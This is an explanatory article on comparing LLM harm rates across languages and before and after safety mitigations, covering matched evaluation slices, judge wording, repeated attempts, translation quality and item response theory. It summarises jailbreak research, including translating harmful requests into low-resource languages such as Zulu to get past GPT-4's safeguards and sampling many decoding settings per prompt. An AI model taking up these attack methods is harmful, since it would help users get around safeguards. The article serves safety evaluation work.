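# Comparing harm rates in low-resource languages: matched evaluation slices and absolute and relative reductions

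## Harm rates and the comparisons made with them

A safety evaluation tests how often a language model gives harmful answers. Evaluators send the model a fixed set of prompts, many of them requests it ought to refuse, and a judge labels each response as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories) or another language model. The harm rate is the share of responses that the judge labels harmful. A published rate should come with its denominator, including both the number and the kind of responses counted.

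Developers track harm rates so that they can lower them. A mitigation is any change to a model or system meant to do this, such as further training on refusals or a filter that stops dangerous prompts before they reach the model. The baseline rate is the harm rate before the change, in the same language and on the same part of the test. Since people now use the same models in many languages, evaluators publish one rate per language, and developers report what a mitigation did in Swahili or Bengali as well as in English. Readers then compare these numbers, often without noticing that the numbers can be used to answer several different questions.

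### From prompts to a rate

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries ran together. They took 699 English prompts from three existing datasets: 251 on jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. They used human translators and translation software to translate the prompts into nine other languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay, and native speakers checked the translations. For some languages, they used only part of the set.

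The Singapore institute then gave the prompts to two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model labelled each response acceptable or unacceptable. It came from a different model family to avoid bias towards related models. Annotators from the participating institutes reviewed the responses in their own languages, and their labels overrode the judge model's where the two differed. For both models, results in the other languages were slightly worse than in English, within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Each language had a single run, and most had few annotators, so the ranking of the languages is less reliable than the overall pattern.

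The overall result also depends on the mix of prompts. Of the five categories, safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest against intellectual-property violations. Jailbreaking prompts make up more than a third of the full set, so a test with a smaller share of them would have given a better overall figure for the same models. Evaluators therefore break results down into slices, which are defined parts of an evaluation, such as the 100 Swahili prompts on violent crime.

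Evaluators also report different measures. Vij and colleagues report an acceptability rate, which counts responses that are both safe and relevant. An off-topic answer can fail that standard without being harmful, so the share of unacceptable responses is not quite a harm rate. Other researchers report how often a model refuses, or an average score. These measures all relate to safety, but a figure of 60% on one has no fixed equivalent on another.

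### Which languages are low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text and annotated data available for training models, though researchers don't agree on exactly which languages qualify. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers, found criteria that ranged from missing datasets and software to a shortage of money, linguists or speakers. Lack of labelled data was the most common, at 39.8%. Researchers also class some widely spoken languages as low-resource, such as Quechua, which has millions of speakers.

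One of two common ways to define low-resource languages in safety work comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts the world's languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the amount of unlabelled text, measured by Wikipedia pages. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 has 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with virtually no data of either kind. Swahili, Zulu and Amharic are in class 2. Classes 2 to 5 together contain only about 3% of languages, so the low-resource languages that appear in safety tests are mostly the ones with more data.

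Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) use a simpler cut-off in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and as high-resource if it makes up more than 1%. Their low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. A language's share of Common Crawl stands in for its share of a particular model's training data, because developers seldom publish what that data contains.

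### Why these languages raise the question

Developers do safety training mostly in English. They rarely do it in other languages, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty had wide multilingual support. Developers reported safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) in more than one language for only five models.

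In 2023, researchers reported a 79% rate of harmful answers from GPT-4 in low-resource languages, and most evaluations since then have found that English safety training carries over only partly to other languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found that the gap between high- and low-resource languages persists. Aziz and colleagues tested three open models from 2024 in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Some of the remaining 56.1% of responses in low-resource languages may have been useless or garbled, so that figure is not the harm rate.

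Other studies report smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same 75 prompts in six languages. Software did the translating and judging. It labelled no English responses unsafe, and 5 to 8 responses (6.7% to 10.7%) in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A few wrong labels would change these figures considerably. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) also reports generally low rates in newer models, with the lowest in English.

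A harm rate can also be low because a model understands the prompts poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that most models gave more harmful answers in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin than in English. The Yoruba figures would probably have been higher had the models understood the prompts better.

### Four large languages in 2026

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) is a July 2026 benchmark that compares recent models across 335 categories of risk taken from laws and policies. The evaluation used two prompts per category in each of English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, or 670 prompts per language and 2,680 in all. A judge model gave each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, so higher scores are safer, the reverse of a harm rate. Different mixes of responses can produce the same average. For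 example, a model scores 0.65 if it refuses 65% of prompts and fully complies with the rest, and also if it refuses 30% and partially answers the other 70%.

Two of the 14 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 in every language. Moderation software in front of both models blocked every prompt, so these scores measure the deployed products and don't show how the models themselves would have answered. The other twelve scored between 0.17 and 0.89. Their scores were on average 0.03 lower on the full four-language set than on the English prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, 0.12, from 0.65 to 0.53. Two models showed no change, and three scored slightly better on the full set.

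Those losses are somewhat smaller than the gap between English and the other three languages, because the four-language average includes the English prompts. Each language has the same number of prompts, so the other three must average about 0.49 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.16 below English. The same correction raises the average loss from 0.03 to about 0.04.

The corrected results are still fairly mild, and it would be a mistake to extend them to low-resource languages in general. English, Spanish and Japanese are all in Joshi and colleagues' top resource class, and Portuguese also has a large presence on the web. If Aziz and colleagues had tested only their high-resource group, they would have seen models refuse most harmful prompts and would have missed the drop to 43.9%.

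### Three comparisons

Harm rates enter into three comparisons that are easy to confuse.

One comparison is between a language's harm rates before and after a mitigation. It tests whether the change made the model safer for people who write in, say, Swahili, and it doesn't require an English rate.

Another comparison is between two languages in one model at one time. The language gap is the difference or ratio between their harm rates. *AIR-BENCH Live*, the joint test of the safety institutes and most of the studies above make this comparison. It can show that Yoruba speakers face a higher rate than English speakers, but not why. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, object to earlier evaluations for this reason. They argue that testing a single finished model cannot separate the effect of its safety training from a weaker command of the language that existed before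 the training.

The remaining comparison is between a mitigation's effects in two languages, and it needs four rates, a baseline rate and a new rate in each language. Yoon and colleagues make this comparison for safety training as a whole. Their measure, Safety Gain, is the share of unsafe responses from a model without safety training minus the share from the same model with it. They calculate it separately for English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Two of their four models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, had fairly even gains across the six languages. Qwen3's gains in several languages were smaller than its gain in English.

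The untrained version approximates a model that never had safety training but may not match one, because the researchers made it by altering the finished model's internal weights so that it largely lost the capacity to refuse. Arabic, Korean and Thai are in the middle tier of Aziz and colleagues, and Chinese is in the top tier, so the results also do not extend to languages such as Yoruba or Khmer.

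Mixing up the comparisons leads to bad inferences. A drop in the Swahili harm rate does not show that the gap with English has closed, because the English rate may have fallen as well. Equal final rates do not prove that both languages benefited equally, because if one language started with a higher rate, its rate fell by more.

Suppose a developer tests a model with 200 paired prompts in English and in "Language L", a hypothetical low-resource language. Paired prompts are the same prompts, or translations of them, in both conditions, so that an evaluator can compare the results prompt by prompt. The developer then applies a mitigation and runs all 200 prompts again in each language.

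| | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16 of 200 (8%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Language L | 80 of 200 (40%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |

Suppose also, for now, that the judge made no mistakes and every response was a usable answer. The model then became safer in both languages, and L had the higher harm rate both before and after the mitigation. Which language gained more depends on the measure, because the harm rate fell by more percentage points in L, but a larger share of the harmful responses disappeared in English.

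## Matching slices before and after a change

In the Language L example, the harm rate fell from 40% to 28% after the mitigation. The developer can attribute that fall to the mitigation only if nothing else that affects the harm rate changed between the two tests. Slices are matched when everything that affects the harm rate is the same in both, except the factor the evaluator wants to compare, which here is the mitigation.

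### What a harm rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine when attack success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another. An attack success rate is the harm rate in a test that tries to provoke harmful answers. A developer who announces a safer model is making a claim about the probability of harmful answers to future user requests, and the rate measured in the test is only an estimate of that probability.

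The probability is the chance that the model gives a harmful response to a prompt drawn from a stated distribution, under stated conditions. The distribution specifies which requests belong to the test and how common each kind is. The conditions include the model's settings and the number of attempts. In symbols, let P be a prompt drawn from the distribution D, let R be the model's response under the conditions C, and let s(R, P) equal 1 if the response is truly harmful and 0 if it isn't. The harm rate then estimates

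Pr[s(R, P) = 1], with P drawn from D and R produced under C.

Two slices are matched when D, C and s are the same in both and only the model differs.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence: the two probabilities must be comparable. They give the example of a medical study that reports three-year survival under the standard treatment and two-year survival under a new one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be wrong. The second is measurement validity: each measured rate must be a sound estimate of its probability. The test prompts must represent the intended requests, and the judge's labels must follow the definition of harm. The judge's errors also must not differ so much between the two models that they produce a gap in the measured rates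 by themselves.

Running the same test before and after a change can still produce an invalid comparison. If the training data for the new version included the benchmark, the model may improve on those prompts but not on others. The procedure also doesn't always need to be identical. An evaluator who measures toxic speech in both English and French needs one definition of toxic speech but can't use the same prompts word for word.

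### What has to stay fixed

Evaluators have few settled rules for matching slices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance from the US standards institute in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network that used to bring together national AI safety institutes, gives more specific advice. It advises evaluators to keep scoring criteria and graders comparable in every case, but to decide how strictly to fix prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. The guide is mainly about capability tests and leaves out refusal testing, but this distinction is also useful for harm rates. A developer who wants to measure a mitigation's effect should fix everything that the mitigation did not itself change.

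The first thing to match is the set of prompts, because benchmark authors often revise it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, in which models "failed" on 31% to 52% of them at the first attempt. Many of the prompts were innocuous, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten prompts on political activities, answering one would clearly have broken the provider's policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. If a developer removed such prompts before testing a new version, the harm rate would fall even if the model answered every remaining prompt exactly as before. Replacing them with harmful requests that models are less likely to refuse could hide a real reduction. Keeping the old prompts avoids both problems but leaves the risk that the new version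 was trained on them. A developer can check for this by running both versions on fresh prompts of the same kind.

Changing the mix of categories can change the overall harm rate even when the prompts within each category stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested six models on HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests in seven categories. On average, the harm rate was 17.5% for the 100 copyright prompts, 15.0% for the 67 cybercrime prompts and zero for the 25 harassment prompts. Weighting the seven category rates by number of prompts gives an overall rate of 9.4%, or 6.8% without the copyright prompts. A developer who dropped that category between two tests would report a fall of more than a quarter even if the model had not changed.

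A change in the mix of prompts can also hide progress. With twice as many copyright prompts, the same category rates would give 11.1% overall. A mitigation that cut every category's rate by a tenth would then seem to make the model slightly worse, because the overall rate would rise from 9.4% to 9.9%. These figures illustrate the effect but don't measure its size, because the category rates don't reproduce the average of about 12% across Zhang's model-by-model results. An evaluator who has the category rates can correct the comparison by applying the same mix to both versions. Ideally, that mix would reflect what users ask, because a benchmark's proportions often reflect little more than how many prompts happened to be written for each category.

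Most products also give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and some put moderation software around it. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, such software accounted for both perfect scores. If a developer tested an old model without it and the successor with it, the harm rate could fall to zero without any improvement in the model. Similarly, new instructions in the system prompt to decline dangerous requests can lower the harm rate of an unchanged model, and more permissive instructions can hide gains from further training. When both the model and the system prompt have changed, a developer can separate their effects by testing each model with each prompt, which takes four runs.

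Decoding settings, such as temperature, control how a model picks each next word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and higher values make its choices more random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at four temperatures, five times each. The models complied least often at the highest temperature, in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects this was partly because the models became less coherent and stopped engaging with the request. A developer who raised the temperature between two tests might therefore record a safety gain when the model had mostly become less coherent, and one who lowered it might miss a real gain. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, received different labels across the five runs, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

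The scoring rule determines whether a partial or hedged answer counts as harmful. In Larsen's detailed test of Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused in 83.1% of responses, gave a partial answer in 10.9% and complied fully in 5.9%. The harm rate is 16.8% if partial answers count and 5.9% if they don't. Switching from the broader rule to the narrower one would cut the rate by almost two thirds even if every response stayed the same. The broader rule can also hide an improvement, because a mitigation that turned full answers into vague ones would not change the rate.

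The judge's instructions should be worded the same way in both tests, because the wording alone can change the measured harm rate. Zhang gave one judge model 12 differently worded instructions that all shared one definition of harm. For a single set of responses from DeepSeek V3, the harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A developer who reworded the instructions between tests could have reported a reduction of 24 percentage points without changing the model. The rate for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 points, so no single correction would convert results from one wording to another for both models. Zhang had no human labels and so could not tell which wording was the most accurate.

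Replacing the judge model has similar effects. Larsen had two judges label about 35,000 responses from two of the models. One labeled 5.6% of them as full compliance, and the other labeled 8.3%. This is fairly easy to fix if the developer has stored the old responses, because one version of one judge can then label both sets. NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs, including the judge's, along with the exact versions and settings. Without these records, the evaluator may have to rerun the old model, which may no longer be available.

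Using the same judge before and after a change is usually necessary but may not be enough. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on a defence for multi-turn conversations, reports that different judges agreed only moderately on individual responses, and it gives results under several judges because an improvement under one might not appear under another. A new model may also write in a style that the old judge classifies less accurately. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the same judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on answers from one model to 58% on answers from another. With a judge this inaccurate, a small change in the harm rate may come from the model's writing style.

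### Repeated attempts

Some tests send each prompt once. Others send it many times, or in many variations, and count the prompt as a failure if any response is harmful. Researchers call both results an attack success rate, but the two rates estimate different probabilities.

Suppose that each response to a prompt is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. One response is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and k responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of the k is harmful is what remains:

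1 − (1 − p)^k

This grows quickly with the number of attempts, even when p is small.

| Chance that one response is harmful | At least one in 10 attempts | At least one in 50 attempts | At least one in 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a developer gives the old model ten attempts per prompt and the new model one, and counts a prompt as harmful if any attempt produces a harmful response. If both models have a 5% chance of a harmful response on each attempt, the measured rate falls from 40.1% to 5% with no real improvement. Using the same number of attempts removes that error, but a very large number can hide a real improvement. If a mitigation halves the chance per attempt from 2% to 1%, the single-attempt rate also halves, but the rate for 392 attempts only falls from just under 100% to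 98.1%.

The figure of 392 comes from a published paper that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. That paper tested two ways of provoking harmful answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model, and reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one. Its own method generated 392 responses to each prompt, eight at each of 49 decoding settings. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the prompt counted as a success if the judge then labelled that response harmful. The established method generated only one response per prompt. The 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a single-response rate. The new method may still be more effective, but we can't conclude that from these two numbers, because even a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer would count as a success 98% of the time under the first procedure.

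Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much of such a difference the extra attempts could explain. Using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, they generated 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts at every decoding setting. The one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, some prompts became less likely to produce a harmful answer, while others that had almost never produced one did so occasionally, often enough to appear at least once in 49 attempts. In another test, with 160 unaltered prompts and 50 attempts at each, the rate for Llama 2 7B was 0.83. An earlier study had reported 0.31 for the same model and prompts with one attempt, though with a different judge.

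Using the formula to convert a published one-shot rate into a rate for k attempts usually gives the wrong answer, because the formula holds for a single prompt with its own p, and an overall harm rate is an average over prompts that can differ greatly. In Larsen's results, Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of responses. If every prompt had carried that same chance, about 70% of them would have produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 attempts. But 68% of the prompts received the same label all 20 times, so the actual share was at most 38%, even counting all of the other 32% and a further 5.9% that complied fully every time. Because the failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts, the only reliable way to measure the rate for 20 attempts is to run each prompt 20 times.

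The one-shot rate suits a claim about people who ask once and read the answer, while a rate for many attempts suits a claim about a determined person who keeps trying. Both are equally correct, but a developer should choose one before comparing the versions, use the same number of attempts for both, and report that number.

### The 79% figure for GPT-4

The best-known harm rate for low-resource languages also involves repeated attempts. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 other languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature 0. Human annotators labelled each response as engaging with the request, rejecting it or unclear.

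The paper's headline figure of 79.04% is the share of requests that drew a harmful response in at least one of four languages. The rate for each language alone was much lower.

| Language | Harmful responses | Unclear responses |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.08% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 65.77% |
| At least one of the four | 79.04% | – |

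The four rates average 35.2%. If successes had been independent across languages, the combined rate would have been 84%, calculated as for repeated attempts but with a different p for each language. The actual rate of 79% is a little lower, presumably because some requests worked in several languages and others in none.

Yong and colleagues explain that they had in mind an attacker who can try several languages and use whichever works, and the combined rate is the right one for that attacker. However, they compare the 79% combined rate for low-resource languages in their introduction with the English rate of under 1%, which comes from a single attempt per request. The combined rate for their four high-resource languages other than English, 10.96%, is a fairer comparison because it also allows several attempts. The low-resource rate is still about seven times as high, so the main finding stands,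 but the gap is much smaller than the one with English.

The difference between the 79% and a rate for one language in 2026 is therefore not a measure of progress. By that comparison, GPT-4's own Zulu rate from 2023, 53%, would count as an improvement of 26 percentage points. The highest rate in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, 10.7%, is also a poor match for the 79%, because it comes from a different model, a smaller set of prompts, other languages and a software judge. Models may well have become safer in these languages since 2023, but subtracting 10.7 from 79 does not show by how much.

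A matched comparison would use the same 520 requests, the same translations into the same four languages, one response per translation, and the same labelling rules. Evaluators could then compare the new model's combined rate with 79.04% and its Zulu rate with 53.08%. The requests have been public for years, so they would also need to check that the result holds on prompts the new model is unlikely to have seen in training.

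### Prompts that drop out of one test

Cleaning up the results of two well-matched tests can undo the matching. Evaluators may drop a prompt because the model's response was incoherent, the software returned an error or the judge's output was unreadable. If they do this separately for each test, they end up with two different sets of prompts.

Consider another 200 prompts in Language L, 100 short and 100 long, but this time some responses may be unusable. The old model gives harmful answers to 20 of the short prompts and 60 of the long ones. The new model behaves the same way, except that it writes gibberish in response to 50 of the long prompts. Suppose these 50 are typical of the long prompts, so the old model gave harmful answers to 30 of them.

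| Prompts counted | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Those usable in each test separately | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 150 (33%) |
| Those usable in both tests | 50 of 150 (33%) | 50 of 150 (33%) |

With separate filtering, the harm rate falls by seven percentage points because the second test has lost half of the long prompts, which had the higher harm rate. The answers to the remaining prompts are no safer. A change in the mix of categories has the same effect, but this change is harder to notice because the evaluator started with identical prompts.

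This is especially likely in low-resource languages, since models produce more unusable text in them. Yong and colleagues kept unclear responses in the total. If they had dropped them in each language separately, about 365 of the 520 requests would have remained in Zulu and only 174 in Hmong. The harm rate would have risen to 76% in Zulu and 86% in Hmong, moving Hmong from well below Zulu to well above it. Readers would then have been comparing the two languages on largely different requests.

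The usual remedy is to keep only the prompts that are usable in both tests and to report how many dropped out, in which test and why. In the example, this correctly shows that the model's usable answers became no safer, but it also introduces bias. The common set contains fewer long prompts than the original 200, so its baseline harm rate is 33% rather than 40%, and it is an easier test than the one the evaluator designed. It also excludes the 50 prompts on which the new model broke down, where the change had its entire effect. On those prompts, 30 harmful answers disappeared, although users got gibberish instead. An evaluator who reports the common set should therefore also give the counts for all 200 prompts.

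The bias is worse when the reason for dropping a response is related to how harmful it is. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89% of the responses they both labelled. Among those, the rate of full compliance was 4.5%, lower than either judge's own rate of 5.6% or 8.3%. Clear refusals are easy to agree on, so keeping only undisputed labels tends to keep refusals and discard borderline answers. Larsen warns that such a filter can also preserve errors that both judges share.

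When only the judge's label is missing, the evaluator can bound the harm rate by counting all the unlabeled responses as harmless and then all of them as harmful. Zhang had to exclude 4.6% of the judge's outputs as unreadable and reports that the main conclusions held under other ways of treating them. The same loss could still be serious for a model with a low harm rate. If 5% of the remaining responses are harmful, the rate for the full set could be anywhere from 4.8% to 9.4%, so a claimed reduction from 8% to 5% might not be real.

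## Matching slices between languages

A developer testing a mitigation in Swahili can send the same prompts before and after the change. But an evaluator comparing Swahili with English needs prompts that are either translated from English or newly written in Swahili, and either choice changes more than the language.

Sometimes the translation is wrong. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with versions in nine other languages. The Bengali version of a prompt about hot-wiring a car asks about heating the car, and the Bengali version of one about selling drugs uses a word for medicine. The safety institutes also had translation problems in their joint test.

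Even a perfect translation can change how a prompt comes across. A request for someone's US Social Security number is easy to translate into Bengali, but some countries have no equivalent of the number, so a Bengali speaker may find the request less threatening than an American would.

### Translated, localised and native prompts

Evaluators can translate an English prompt literally, adapt it to local circumstances, or ask a speaker of the language to write a new one.

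| Prompts | What stays the same as in English | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | The request, its topic and its intended severity | Natural phrasing, local relevance and, through errors, the meaning |
| Localised | The type of harm and the intent | Names, institutions and idioms, and with them how hard the prompt is |
| Native | At most the category of harm | Topic, severity and wording |

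With translated prompts, an evaluator can compare responses prompt by prompt and count the requests that a model refused in English but answered in Language L. Differences in topic cannot explain that count. But a translated set covers only the harms that its English-speaking writers thought of, in sentences that speakers of Language L may never write. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which translated text provoked less toxic output than text originally written in the language. A translated set may therefore understate the harm rate that local users face.

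Native prompts avoid this, but they make it hard to compare languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of prompts on controversial topics and 5% of prompts on serious crimes, both in English and in L. If the English set has equal numbers of both types, the English harm rate is 17.5%. If four fifths of the native L prompts are on controversial topics, the rate in L is 25%. The evaluator measures a language gap of 7.5 percentage points, even though the model's harm rate for each type of prompt is the same in both languages.

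Weighting both sets to the same mix would remove this gap. This requires severity labels that mean the same thing in both languages. Even then, two native prompts with the same label can differ in how openly they state a harmful aim.

Localised prompts sound more natural than direct translations and still have English partners, but they match those partners less closely. For example, a localiser might replace an American bank in a prompt about fraud with a mobile-money service that people in Kenya use. If the model answers one prompt and refuses the other, the cause could be the language or the mobile-money service.

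### Three datasets

LinguaSafe, a benchmark by Ning and colleagues, combines all three kinds of data. It has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, of which only Bengali and Malay are classed as low-resource, based on their share of Common Crawl. The native texts come from forums, social media and other online sources, and native speakers helped to find some of these sources. Two classifiers then picked out the harmful texts, so the selection may favour kinds of harm that the classifiers already recognised.

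For the rest, Ning and colleagues adapted English safety datasets. Google Translate or a language model produced a first version. A language model then checked it against requirements such as preserving the harmful intent and rewrote weak translations, and human annotators corrected the results. In samples of the data, the full process reduced the error rate from 71% with plain translation by a language model to 12% for Bengali, and from 36% to 3% for Malay. With plain translation alone, translation errors could have caused part of any gap in harm rates between the two languages. The corrected Bengali data still has four times the error rate of the corrected Malay data.

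Each entry also has one of four severity levels, from harmless requests that look risky to severe crimes. Four language models proposed the levels, and human reviewers revised them. These labels help evaluators compare similar material across languages.

The benchmark's main score for each language pools native, translated and adapted data. These "vulnerability scores" aren't harm rates, because they combine the rate of unsafe responses with results from a multiple-choice test of recognising harmful content. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 15.6 in English, 19.9 in Malay, 24.5 in Bengali and 30.5 in Hungarian, where higher is worse. Hungarian may have been its weakest language, or the Hungarian material may have been harder, and the pooled scores can't separate the two. Zhang and colleagues make the related criticism that only a fraction of the prompts are native and that these have no matched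 counterparts in other languages.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) separate literal prompts from localised ones in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Their dataset, LoDNA, starts from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that models should refuse. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected Google's translation of each prompt, then rewrote it to suit local culture and usage. Each literal prompt therefore has a localised version in the same language with the same harmful intent, so evaluators can measure the effect of localisation alone.

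The researchers examined the internal states of small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) instead of measuring harm rates, because they considered language models unreliable judges in the African languages they studied. For English, they averaged a model's internal states over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over safe ones. This gave a direction along which the model separates harmful from safe requests. They repeated the subtraction in each African language and calculated how much of the English difference reappeared.

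The figure was less than 10% for nearly every pairing of model and language, with both literal and localised prompts. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localised ones. Localising the prompts had no consistent effect. In Qwen2.5, it lowered the figure from 8.6% to 6.6% for Twi but raised it from −1.2% to 0.5% for Amharic.

Oppong and colleagues also calculated the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, which averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. This measure is rough because it misses refusals in unusual words or in another language, and garbled output also lowers it. Still, in these small models, switching from English to an African language made far more difference than switching from literal to localised wording. Harm rates in larger models might show a different pattern.

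*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a subset of the English queries from a Google project in which 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, wrote 8,091 queries about sensitive issues in their fields. GPT-5 wrote rules for how an assistant should handle each query, and two other models wrote one dialogue that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then translated the rules and dialogues into African languages. The concerns are local, but UbuntuGuard is not a native set because its text was machine-translated from English written by models.

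The team scored the translations automatically and discarded an item if either its rules or its dialogue scored below 70%. This left 2,307 of 3,572 test items, in ten languages. All 435 Swahili items remained, but only 98 of 388 Igbo items and none of the Tumbuka items did. As with unusable responses, filtering each language separately undid some of the matching. The remaining Igbo items are the ones that Google translated well, and they may be simpler than the Swahili ones. The Igbo items also came from Nigerian queries, while the Swahili items came from Kenyan ones.

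UbuntuGuard tests how well a model detects rule violations in other models' conversations. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of violations the model detects with the share of its flags that are correct. Abdullahi and colleagues first changed the language of the dialogue, then that of the rules as well.

| Model | All in English | African-language dialogue, English rules | Both in an African language |
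|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Most of DeepSeek-3.1's drop came from changing the language of the dialogue. For gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, translating the rules caused more of the drop. Testing only the two extremes would have shown both drops but not their causes. PolyGuard had almost no gap between languages, but only because it also did poorly in English.

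### Item response theory

Native speakers can check translations by hand, but this is slow. Zhang and colleagues instead use the models' responses to find prompts that work differently in one language. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing.

A pupil's percentage on an exam depends both on the pupil's ability and on how hard the questions were. Item response theory estimates the two separately. It gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale, and chooses the values that best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a safety test, models take the place of pupils, prompts take the place of questions, and a safe response counts as a right answer. If θ is a model's overall safety and β is a prompt's difficulty, the simplest version is

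Pr[safe] = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the model's safety equals the prompt's difficulty, the chance of a safe response is 50%. The chance is 88% if safety is 2 units higher than difficulty, and 98% if it is 4 units higher. A common extension multiplies the difference by a number α, which is larger for prompts that more sharply separate safer models from less safe ones.

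Zhang and colleagues use that extension and add three terms for language. For model j, prompt i and language L,

Pr[safe] = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

Here δ_jL is the change in model j's safety when it works in L, γ_L is the extra difficulty that L adds to every prompt for every model, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty of prompt i in L after allowing for the other terms. All three are zero in English, the reference language.

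A high τ means that equally safe models fail on this prompt more often in L than its difficulty in English and the general effect of the language would predict. Testing experts call this differential item functioning. A maths question about cricket scores can have the same problem, because pupils who have never watched cricket may do worse on it than equally able pupils who have.

For example, suppose a model has θ = 2, a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1, and the model itself is no less safe in L, so δ = 0. In English, the chance of an unsafe response is 12%. If L makes every prompt harder by 0.5, the chance rises to 18%. If this prompt also has τ = 2 in L, it rises to 62%.

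The researchers could not separate γ from τ using the responses alone. If every prompt were one unit harder in Swahili, that unit could be counted once in γ or separately in each prompt's τ. They therefore picked the 40 anchor prompts whose results differed least between languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for these prompts. They also assumed that most of the other prompts' τ values were small.

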